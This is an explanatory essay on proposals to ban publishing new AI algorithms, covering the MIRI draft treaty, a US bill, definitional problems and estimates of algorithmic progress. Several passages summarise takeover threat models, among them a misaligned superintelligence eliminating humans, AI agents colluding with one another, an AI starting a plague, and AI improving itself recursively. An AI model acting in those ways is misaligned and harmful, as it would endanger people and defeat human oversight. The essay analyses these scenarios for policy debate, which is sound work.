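# Banning the Publication of New AI Algorithms to Prevent Superintelligence

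## The proposal and the argument behind it

A ban on publishing new AI algorithms would make it illegal to share better methods of building, training or running AI with the public or other researchers. Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They propose it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Most of their plan concerns computer chips, which they want governments to gather at sites that international inspectors can monitor. They also want to ban publication because they expect better algorithms to let a dangerous project use fewer chips.

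### Chips, data and algorithms

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts out as billions of more or less random numbers. A training program gives the model some text, has it guess the next word or piece of a word (a "token"), measures how wrong the guess was, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this across trillions of words, which takes months, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can work out what it will do by looking at 500 billion of them, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted".

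The text is the data. The chips supply compute, the arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithms are the methods for arranging the numbers, calculating each adjustment, and laying out the arithmetic on a chip. Yudkowsky and Soares give some examples in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay in the online supplement to their book. Mixture-of-Experts is a way of arranging a model so that each token passes through only some of its weights. FlashAttention performs a standard calculation faster by using details of the chip's design. GRPO is a method of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the first long run.

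Better algorithms can substitute for chips. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that costs around $30,000, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. One chip would need about 500 years, and eight would need about 60. If someone found a method that reached the same ability with a tenth of the operations, the eight chips would finish in about six years, and another discovery of the same size would cut that to under eight months. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

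Chips are also much easier for a government to find than algorithms. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. The largest datacenters hold hundreds of thousands of these chips and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, draw about as much power as a small city. An algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics or a few hundred lines of code, and anyone who understands it can reproduce it elsewhere from memory.

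### How AI research reaches its readers

In a typical AI paper, researchers change a known way of training a model and compare the result with the old version on standard tests. They usually post the paper online as a free preprint before any outside expert has checked it. They may also submit it to a large annual conference, where other researchers review it, and many put their code in a public repository so that anyone can run the method the same day. Publishing a method is separate from releasing a model's weights, since a company can describe how it trained a model without releasing the weights, or release them and say little about the training.

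Proponents of a ban most often cite the paper "Attention Is All You Need", which eight researchers working at Google posted in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, a neural network design. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer processes all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. For each word, it scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in that proportion. Within a year another company, OpenAI, had used the design to train its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) model.

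Yudkowsky and Soares write that this one paper set off the whole LLM revolution, because it made training useful AIs practical on specialised commercial hardware. PauseAI, a campaign group that also wants limits on the publication of training algorithms, credits the transformer with virtually all recent progress in AI. Both claims have merit but are simplified. Researchers had been using attention, the scoring step, in translation systems since 2014, and the transformer would have mattered far less without the large quantities of chips and text that companies later devoted to it. Still, the transformer is a very good example of how a published method spreads beyond its owner's control.

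### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Part of the idea is older than the book. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train an AI, and wanted governments to lower it over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. That measure would not restrict the algorithms themselves.

Before the book came out, a contributor to an online forum had also asked what a government policy against research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems more capable in general than humanity, could look like. The question was specifically about banning the research rather than slowing AI down. The contributor suggested, for example, making it illegal to write an AGI, to pay someone to make one, or to conspire to do so, and reported that none of the five to ten people asked earlier had thought about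 it. The contributor also anticipated Yudkowsky and Soares's argument by remarking that a ban people can physically evade would still slow the research, since researchers like to have thoughts they can publish and like to think that society approves of their work.

The fullest statement of the publication ban is *Why a research ban?*, a short page in the book's supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about efficient algorithms in private, and that some people might set up underground networks to share results. But they argue that most people avoid doing things that would bring international law enforcement after them, so outlawing the publication of clever new algorithms would deter nearly all individuals (they guess 99.9 percent) and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also lose most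 of their academic funding. They add that nobody knows whether today's systems are one breakthrough or five away from AIs that can do AI research and build still smarter AIs.

The book states the proposal more briefly but no less strictly. Chapter 13, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The chapter also says it should not be legal "to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques", and that humanity probably cannot survive if such publication stays legal. The authors say that this brings them no joy.

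The chapter and the supplement agree on banning publication but are less clear about what else the law should cover. The supplement page has "research ban" in its title and says AI research would slow down a lot if it were illegal, but its guess about deterrence is about people who publish. In the longer essay, whose contents they call first-draft ideas, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a law against publishing certain research or performing certain experiments, and suggest export controls that would require a government licence to share such work. Their summary of chapter 13 is about banning advanced AI development altogether.

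A publication ban forbids sharing a new algorithm with the public or other researchers. A research ban forbids the work itself, even if the results never leave the laboratory, and a development ban forbids training the model. A company that improved its algorithms in secret would therefore break a research ban but comply with a publication ban. This is a realistic possibility because a few large companies train the most capable models.

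Yudkowsky's more recent writing emphasises hardware again. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he summarises a draft treaty by MIRI as requiring all specialised chips to be kept in a limited number of datacenters under international supervision.

### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their premises, and they might put some of them differently. Laid out in order, the argument for a publication ban seems to need these:

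1. Superintelligence built by present methods would probably be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares say something stronger, that everyone on Earth would die.
2. Limits on compute lose force as algorithms improve. If consumer hardware ever sufficed to train powerful AI, they argue, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become onerous and would fail sooner anyway.
3. Free publication is a main way in which algorithms improve and spread. Their evidence on the supplement page is the transformer paper.
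4. A criminal law would deter nearly everyone who now does or shares this research.
5. Police and intelligence agencies could handle the rest, with the same conviction that they would bring to people who enrich uranium in a garage.
6. The harm averted outweighs the cost. The book has it that life would change little for most people if some "mad scientists" lost their jobs.

The first two claims are reasons to do something about algorithms, but only the claim about publication is a reason to ban publishing them. If that claim is false, and most of the progress that matters happens inside companies that keep their methods secret, a publication ban would not prevent that progress even if everything else on the list were true. A proponent would then have to argue for a research ban, which is harder to enforce and more intrusive.

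Existing LLMs also complicate the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a freeze on new models would stop algorithms from improving, because people could study the inner workings of current ones, pick up a few insights into how intelligence works, and use them to invent methods efficient enough to evade monitoring. If they are right, a law against future papers would not cover some of the material needed for the next breakthrough, because people already have it on their hard drives.

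The claims about deterrence and policing depend on each other, since agencies can only handle the researchers who defy the ban if they are few and make slow progress. Yudkowsky observes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would not give us 5 percent more time, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people working in parallel. He means this as an argument for a universal law over piecemeal action. But if many researchers add little to the speed of the field, then removing nearly all of them also slows it by less than the headcount suggests. He could reply that outlaws would also lose their funding, their colleagues and their access to one another's results, and those losses would probably cause most of the slowdown.

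### Who accepts the first premise

The case for the ban depends on the danger being real, and Yudkowsky and Soares spend much of the book arguing that it is. They say that training an AI to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue goals, that developers cannot choose those goals with any precision, and that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to keep humans around and would be fully capable of getting rid of them.

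Kraus finds the case intriguing but unproven, and says it leaves three questions open. One is how hard it is to align a superintelligence, or make its goals compatible with human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, where hidden defects are damaging or fatal. Kraus answers that analogies can mislead. The book also draws heavily on natural selection, which produced humans who crave ice cream, but natural selection had no engineers who could stop the process, test the results and make changes. He is hopeful mainly because AI systems of the near future might help with alignment research while still being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem independently would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

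He also asks whether a misaligned AI would win. Intelligence is not the same as power, and better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would hinder the AI, as would cheap AI monitors reading everything it writes. Billions of other capable AI agents might oppose it too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents could just as well collude with each other.

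Kraus's remaining question is what happens before superintelligence arrives. In the book's takeover story, the world has no meaningful AI regulation and never suspects an AI of starting a plague. Kraus thinks visible harms would provoke a response well before that point. He also argues that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The authors answer the first point by saying that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. Their list of short answers allows that there may be warning shots but says governments must prepare now to make use of them. They answer the second by saying that tests on an AI too weak to kill everyone cannot show how a stronger one will behave, much as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will work near Mars. Kraus objects that this reply assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of AI. His objection seems fair, since the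 authors do not make clear why they expect such a break.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, rejects the premise outright. The reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, which makes any very intelligent system a world-steering agent by definition. The reviewer also argues that language models only predict, and that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan are conventional software that people can read. The objection to the definition has some merit, but the description of agents is out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) to build planning and tool use into the models' weights.

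Estimates of the danger vary widely. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) puts MIRI's probability that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99 percent, though it notes that MIRI's staff are cagey about the number, and puts Alexander's own below 25 percent. Nearly 3,000 AI experts surveyed in late 2023 gave a median probability of 5 percent that AI leads to human extinction, according to Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). These figures bear only indirectly on the premise, which is about what follows if someone builds superintelligence by present methods. A person who doubts that anyone will manage it can answer 5 percent and still accept the premise. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, advocates of AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but disagree more about whether humans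 would die out as a result.

A ban may be justified with much less confidence than MIRI has. Kraus has doubts, but he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Alexander is warier of this reasoning because people have often called for drastic action against catastrophes that never came, and the fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions. He still thinks AI deserves more concern than most such scares. Mowshowitz goes further and agrees that it would be best if everyone coordinated so that nobody tried to build superintelligence until humanity was much better prepared, but he does not endorse the book's programme. He wants governments to start building the capacity to agree and enforce a treaty in case they need one.

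## What exactly the law would forbid

A legislature that wanted to follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice would first have to decide which acts to outlaw, because they have not drafted a criminal statute. The candidates include publishing an algorithm, doing the research behind it, funding or teaching that research, releasing a model's weights, and building the system.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did nearly all of these with R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. It did the research, trained the model, and in January 2025 put the weights and a paper about the training online. A publication ban would have stopped only the paper. People could still have downloaded the model, and DeepSeek's engineers would still have known how to make a better one. Under a ban on releasing weights, nobody outside the company could have run R1 itself, but other groups could have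 used the paper to train similar models.

Official proposals to restrict openness in AI may target model weights rather than papers. In a 2024 action plan for the US State Department, the company Gladstone AI suggested that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the release of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison as a penalty. Someone who downloads the weights can run and fine-tune the model, which may be dangerous enough, but the weights do not include instructions for training a better model on fewer chips. The argument that better algorithms defeat chip limits therefore supports a ban on releasing weights only indirectly, because people might learn new methods by studying existing models, as Yudkowsky and Soares worry they will.

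### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

MIRI staff have written a much more detailed research ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence. The paper also appeared in the proceedings of an AI safety conference in July 2026.

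The treaty regulates the building of models by counting the operations used in training. It would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. The earlier example's 70-billion-weight model, at 6 × 10²⁴, would use six times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations but only about 18 days for one of 10²². A small laboratory could therefore own its chips legally and run about twenty experiments a year, each just under 10²² operations, without telling anyone. Only a rule about research would stop it from using those experiments to look for better algorithms.

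Article VIII is that rule. It restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, meaning the methods by which each state checks that the others are complying. It names four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing resources it needs;
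- methods of training across scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or methods optimised to evade the treaty's limits on operations;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The items on chips go well beyond the book's call to stop publishing AI techniques, and could restrict the research of a chip designer who has never trained a model. Scher and colleagues include them because efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret datacenter easier to hide, and because new manufacturing methods could produce chips that nobody is tracking.

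The item on training methods comes closest to a ban on new algorithms, but it is unclear how much it covers. The words "significantly" and "dramatically" seem to allow modest improvements, but according to the commentary on the article, the ban would have to extend to any work that could make AIs more capable or cheaper to train. The difference matters because small gains multiply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the necessary operations by a factor of three each year. Twelve methods that each saved a tenth of the compute would together do slightly better, cutting it to about 28% of the original, though none of them would look dramatic. Article VIII might allow all twelve if read literally, but if read with the commentary, it would forbid a large part of ordinary AI research.

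The article and the commentary also differ on inference, which means running a finished model. The article refers to methods for training, while the commentary's intended scope also includes better algorithms for inference. A regulator could probably cover those anyway, since the four kinds are only examples of what meets a broader test.

A Research Controls division, part of the treaty's technical body, would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research. Article VIII does not assign the four kinds of restricted research to either class, so a laboratory doing such research could not tell from the treaty whether it had to stop.

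The word "publishing" appears in a paragraph that bars states from assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. The paragraph's examples are funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. It is narrower than the book's proposal in one respect, because it does not mention papers on controlled research. It is also much broader, because it covers funders, cloud providers and doctoral supervisors even if they have never written a paper on AI.

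The paragraph binds only states, so a national law would have to bind individuals. Scher and colleagues want each state to be responsible for preventing all of these acts on its own territory, even when a project is split between several countries. For example, a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The next article requires states to penalise people who conduct restricted research, but it does not specifically mention people who publish or teach it.

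Teaching is probably the hardest of these activities to regulate. A lecture on the transformer describes a method that has been public since 2017, so it would be odd to call it new research. But a seminar in which students learn to design and test new architectures prepares them to do prohibited research, even if nobody mentions a prohibited result. A university could not tell from Article VIII which courses it would have to close.

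The treaty still allows and encourages work on specific applications. Its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. The exemption applies only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so a medical or scientific purpose is not enough by itself.

The transformer paper shows how difficult this would be in practice. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the design mainly as a better way to translate, and its headline results were scores for translating English into German and French. A regulator in 2017 could have treated it as research on a specific application and allowed its publication. But the paper also reported that the best French model trained in three and a half days on eight chips, using a small fraction of the compute its rivals needed. A regulator looking for large savings in compute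 should have noticed that.

Research that serves both harmless and dangerous purposes is called dual-use. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but nobody has a comparable way to inspect an algorithm and tell what people will use it for.

The treaty would let its Research Controls division change the definition of restricted research, and the boundary between controlled and prohibited work, when conditions change or when researchers ask it to. Scher and colleagues suggest that the division might later need to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. They also want it to be able to restrict approaches other than machine learning, such as AI inspired by the brain, if these look likely to lead to superintelligence. This flexibility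 is sensible in such a fast-moving field. But a student could start a thesis legally and find it prohibited before finishing, and the officials who run the ban would have a large say in how far it extends.

The article is broad, but its commentary suggests that domestic efforts could start modestly, with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These are probably also the easiest parts to administer, since conferences, preprint sites and grant agencies are few and operate in public, while experiments happen on private machines. But a law that stopped there would barely affect a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results secret.

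### Bills that ban the system

Legislators have so far focused on superintelligence itself. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek to ban it. The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. It would also pause the development of certain advanced models and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would then need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute such models. The bill is still in committee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*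 (2026), it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies have endorsed it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill's introduction that the United States would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in.

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from the beginning of the month, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance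 across most domains. Both also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. The earlier wording arguably covers chatbots already on sale. The later wording is narrower, but a system could still meet it by outperforming ordinary people in most domains, without coming near the best humans in any.

Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals unaffiliated with a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly violated the law. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compared the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons when it announced the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

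However, the sponsors' summaries do not list publishing, teaching or funding research as offences. A paper is not an AI system, and a researcher who posts a faster way to train models does not develop or distribute superintelligence in the ordinary sense of those words. Someone who released the weights of a superintelligent model would be distributing it. The penalties also apply to attempts to circumvent the prohibitions, so a prosecutor might try to charge someone who published a method specifically to help an illegal project. A court might also decide that "developing" a system includes a company's research in preparation for training it. Neither reading would come close to a general ban on publishing algorithms.

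New algorithms would weaken the act less than they would weaken a limit on operations, at least on paper. The act defines superintelligence mainly by what the system can do, so it would apply to one trained on eight chips as much as to one trained on 100,000, and no discovery would make the prohibition obsolete. But an algorithm that made eight chips enough would make the act much harder to enforce, because the new department would have to find eight chips instead of 100,000.

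### Subject, effect and intent

A legislature that also wanted to forbid new algorithms would have to define which ones. It could define them by subject, measured effect or the author's intent, and Article VIII includes elements of all three.

A definition by subject is a list of topics, such as the architecture, training and running of neural networks. Article VIII takes this approach to chip design. Researchers can usually tell before they start whether a list covers their work, and officials can apply it without running experiments. But a list will include much harmless research and miss dangerous research on topics nobody thought to list.

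A law could also define forbidden methods by their measured effect, which is closer to what proponents of a ban worry about. It might forbid any method that reaches a fixed score on a fixed set of tests with at least 20 percent less compute than the best public method. Article VIII's item on training methods is a looser version of this rule, with adverbs instead of a number. But somebody has to run the comparison, and that is the kind of research proponents want to stop. The result may also depend on scale, since a method can help a small model and do nothing for a large one, or the reverse, and under the treaty nobody could train the large model to find out.

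A definition based on intent spares people who discover something dangerous while working on something else. Article VIII comes close to such a definition by restricting methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits on operations. But an algorithm works equally well whatever its inventor intended, and authors can describe their aims however they like. Lawmakers would also have to decide which intention matters. Hardly any researchers want to endanger humanity, some want to build superintelligence, and a great many want to make training cheaper.

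A law could also give intent a smaller role. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act, so the law could define the forbidden algorithms by subject or effect and punish only people who knew they were publishing one or recklessly ignored the risk that they were.

### Six hard cases

To see how the definitions differ, imagine three laws. The subject law covers new architectures, training methods and inference methods for neural networks. The effect law covers anything that cuts the compute needed to train a general-purpose model by at least 20 percent. The intent law covers work meant to make such models more capable or cheaper to train. They would probably treat six difficult cases like this:

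| Case | Subject law | Effect law | Intent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster attention method | Forbidden | Depends on how the law counts compute | Forbidden |
| An interpretability paper that also improves training | Forbidden in part | Forbidden if the saving is large enough | Allowed |
| An optimiser for weather models | Forbidden | Unknown until someone tries it on a general-purpose model | Allowed |
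| A theorem in pure mathematics | Allowed | Allowed until someone turns it into a working method | Allowed |
| A negative result | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A method found by an AI system | Forbidden | Forbidden if the saving is large enough | Unclear |

FlashAttention speeds up attention, the transformer's scoring step, by moving less data between a chip's small, fast memory and its larger, slower one. It does slightly more arithmetic than the standard method but finishes sooner. It would therefore show no saving under a law that counted operations, but a large one under a law that counted hours of chip time. Chip time matters more to someone with 16 hidden H100s. But the hours saved depend on the chip, so whether a paper was legal might depend on which hardware the regulator used for the test.

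**The interpretability paper.** Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and many researchers hope it will help them find out whether an AI is safe. But a researcher who discovers that certain parts of a model do nothing useful has also learned how to train a smaller one.

This case is particularly awkward for MIRI because Scher and colleagues say the conditions for lifting the halt may include a strong field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years. If studying existing models also teaches people to build more efficient ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, alignment researchers would have to keep some of their findings private. The controlled class in Article VIII might suit them, since they could do the research under monitoring and give any training trick to the authorities instead of publishing it. But they would lose some of the outside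 criticism that open publication brings, which is a serious drawback in a field where mistakes could be so dangerous.

**The weather optimiser.** An optimiser is the procedure that decides how much to adjust each weight after a wrong guess. Most optimisers do not depend on what the numbers represent, so one that a meteorologist designed for forecasts might also work for a language model. Developers have used the Adam optimiser to train many large language models, although "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", the 2014 paper that introduced it, tested it on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying film reviews.

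Article VIII explicitly permits climate modelling, but only if the work does not advance general capabilities. The meteorologist probably does not know whether it does, and could find out only by testing the optimiser on a language model, which might itself be restricted research. The intent law treats the meteorologist fairly but does not stop an AI company from reading the paper.

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers called matrices, and mathematicians have spent decades looking for ways to do this in fewer steps. The methods that are best in theory save time only on matrices far larger than any computer could handle, so they are useless in practice. All three laws would allow a paper on such a method, and this seems right. A government that forbade it would have to police much of linear algebra and would gain little until someone found a practical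 version, which it could restrict then.

Suppose researchers test a promising idea and publish a negative result. The effect law allows the paper because there is no improvement to measure. The intent law forbids it because the researchers were trying to find one. Publishing the result helps rivals avoid wasting scarce chips on the same idea, and if only one of twenty ideas works, a list of the nineteen failures reveals which one. But forbidding publication could keep a government from learning that a feared shortcut to superintelligence does not work, which it would very much like to know.

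An engineer might ask an AI system to speed up a training program and find the next morning that it has invented a new algorithm. The system has no intention that a court would recognise, and the engineer may have wanted only a lower electricity bill. It is also unclear what a publication ban would do here, because the company could use the algorithm immediately without publishing it. A research ban would fit this case better, provided that it held the company responsible for research done by its machines.

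This case has become much less hypothetical. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, the sponsors were claiming in a press release in the Orlando Advocate that AI models can automate research to build smarter AI. Casar said, according to Common Dreams, that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the press release, he added that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. Restricting the systems that can do this research avoids the question of who the author is and also covers unpublished methods.

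A workable law would probably have to combine the definitions. It could use a list of subjects to decide who must submit their work for review, have experts judge the work's likely effect, and reserve prison for people who broke the rules knowingly or recklessly. Article VIII is fairly close to this, with its broad categories and a specialist body to interpret them. But researchers in the listed fields would then need permission to publish anything, including the great majority whose work turned out to be harmless.

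## Why proponents say limits on computing power are not enough

The second premise of the argument for a ban is that limits on chips cannot prevent superintelligence on their own, because algorithms keep improving. If chip limits were enough, it would be hard to justify making researchers ask permission to publish. How soon chip limits would fall short depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that differ enormously.

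### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Suppose that a capability takes C operations to train today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. After t years, the capability takes

C / gᵗ

operations. If g is 3, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 4 × 10²² in five years, because 3⁵ is 243. If g is 6, it will need only about 1.3 × 10²¹.

If the MIRI treaty left research alone and the computation needed for this capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a training run for it would drop below the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ operations after about two years and below the monitoring threshold of 10²² after a little over six. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 6 each year, the run would drop below those thresholds after about fifteen months and just under four years, respectively.

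The number of chips falls in the same proportion. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, finishing a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. Five years later, twelve would be enough if g were 3, and the treaty would let anyone keep up to sixteen without monitoring. If g were 6, a single chip could finish the run in 37 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 takes only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to watch a large share of the world's chips from the beginning or keep adding smaller clusters to their list.

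### How fast algorithms improve

The simplest way to estimate g is to pick a level of performance that an old model reached and measure how little compute a newer method needs to match it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7 a year. But such estimates might vary about tenfold depending on whether the target performance is easy or difficult to reach, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022).

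The factor of 3 that MIRI uses comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They began with a standard formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers estimate the other constants from data. Bigger models and more text both reduce the loss, but with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing the weights and text by a percentage that compounds every year, and they looked for the percentage that best fitted the results.

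They found that the necessary compute halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. This makes g about 3, but possibly as low as 1.8 or as high as 5.3. They also estimated the transformer by itself cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, with an even wider interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

Their study covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training, and leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Estimates that include some of this later training are mostly higher. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts models' scores on many tests onto one scale and gives a factor of about 6 a year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 across different families of models. A cruder check, which involves finding newer models that match older ones with less compute, gives a median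 of about 10. Individual results run from 2 to 400, and the researchers consider this method quite unreliable.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, studied models from 2023 to 2025 in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The median trend shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year. The factor is about 60 in an average that weights some levels more heavily, based on his own judgement.

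The higher figure should not be extrapolated far, because after five years at that pace, one H100 could do in half a minute what would take it about 800 years today. The results for individual levels range from about 2 to 30,000, which Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took as a sign that the method was unreliable. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Shah added that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to do well on tests, and that reasoning models need less computing power for training partly because they use more when they answer. He still agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. Scher expects about 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

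Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey of these estimates, puts the rate at a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Its author says this is a guess that might be different on another day. The 2024 study assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of growth might be up to nine times slower as a result.

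The survey also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other AI systems. If so, a company could comply with the ban and still make training much cheaper by paying for better text.

The central estimates would have these effects on a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today:

| Source | Yearly factor | Time until the capability takes 10²² operations |
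|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 6.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI's survey | 10 | 3.0 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 16 | 2.5 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 60 | 1.7 years |

Although the factors differ twentyfold, the times differ by less than a factor of four. If any of these rates continued under the treaty, a fixed limit would become fairly useless against this capability within a decade. But nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take with today's methods. If it would take 10³⁰ operations, that requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in almost 13 years at a factor of 3 a year, and in six years at a factor of 10.

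### MIRI's three worries

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because limits on computing power may not be enough, given steady progress in algorithms, sudden jumps, and methods other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produced today's AI.

Each year, steady progress in algorithms, which Scher and colleagues call the "fast grind", would make the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch three times smaller. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The researchers are unsure whether governments could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

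Governments could instead lower the limit over time, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. Miotti (2023) drafted such a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. It also starts with a ban above 10²⁴ operations, and its members would review the number at least once a year because they expect dangerous AI to need less compute over time. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence but not research into algorithms in general. This approach could work for a while, but if g were 6, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ after five years to keep forbidding the same capabilities. One H100 can do that many operations in under four days. Governments would then have to find everyone who owned even one good chip, which is the kind of monitoring Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

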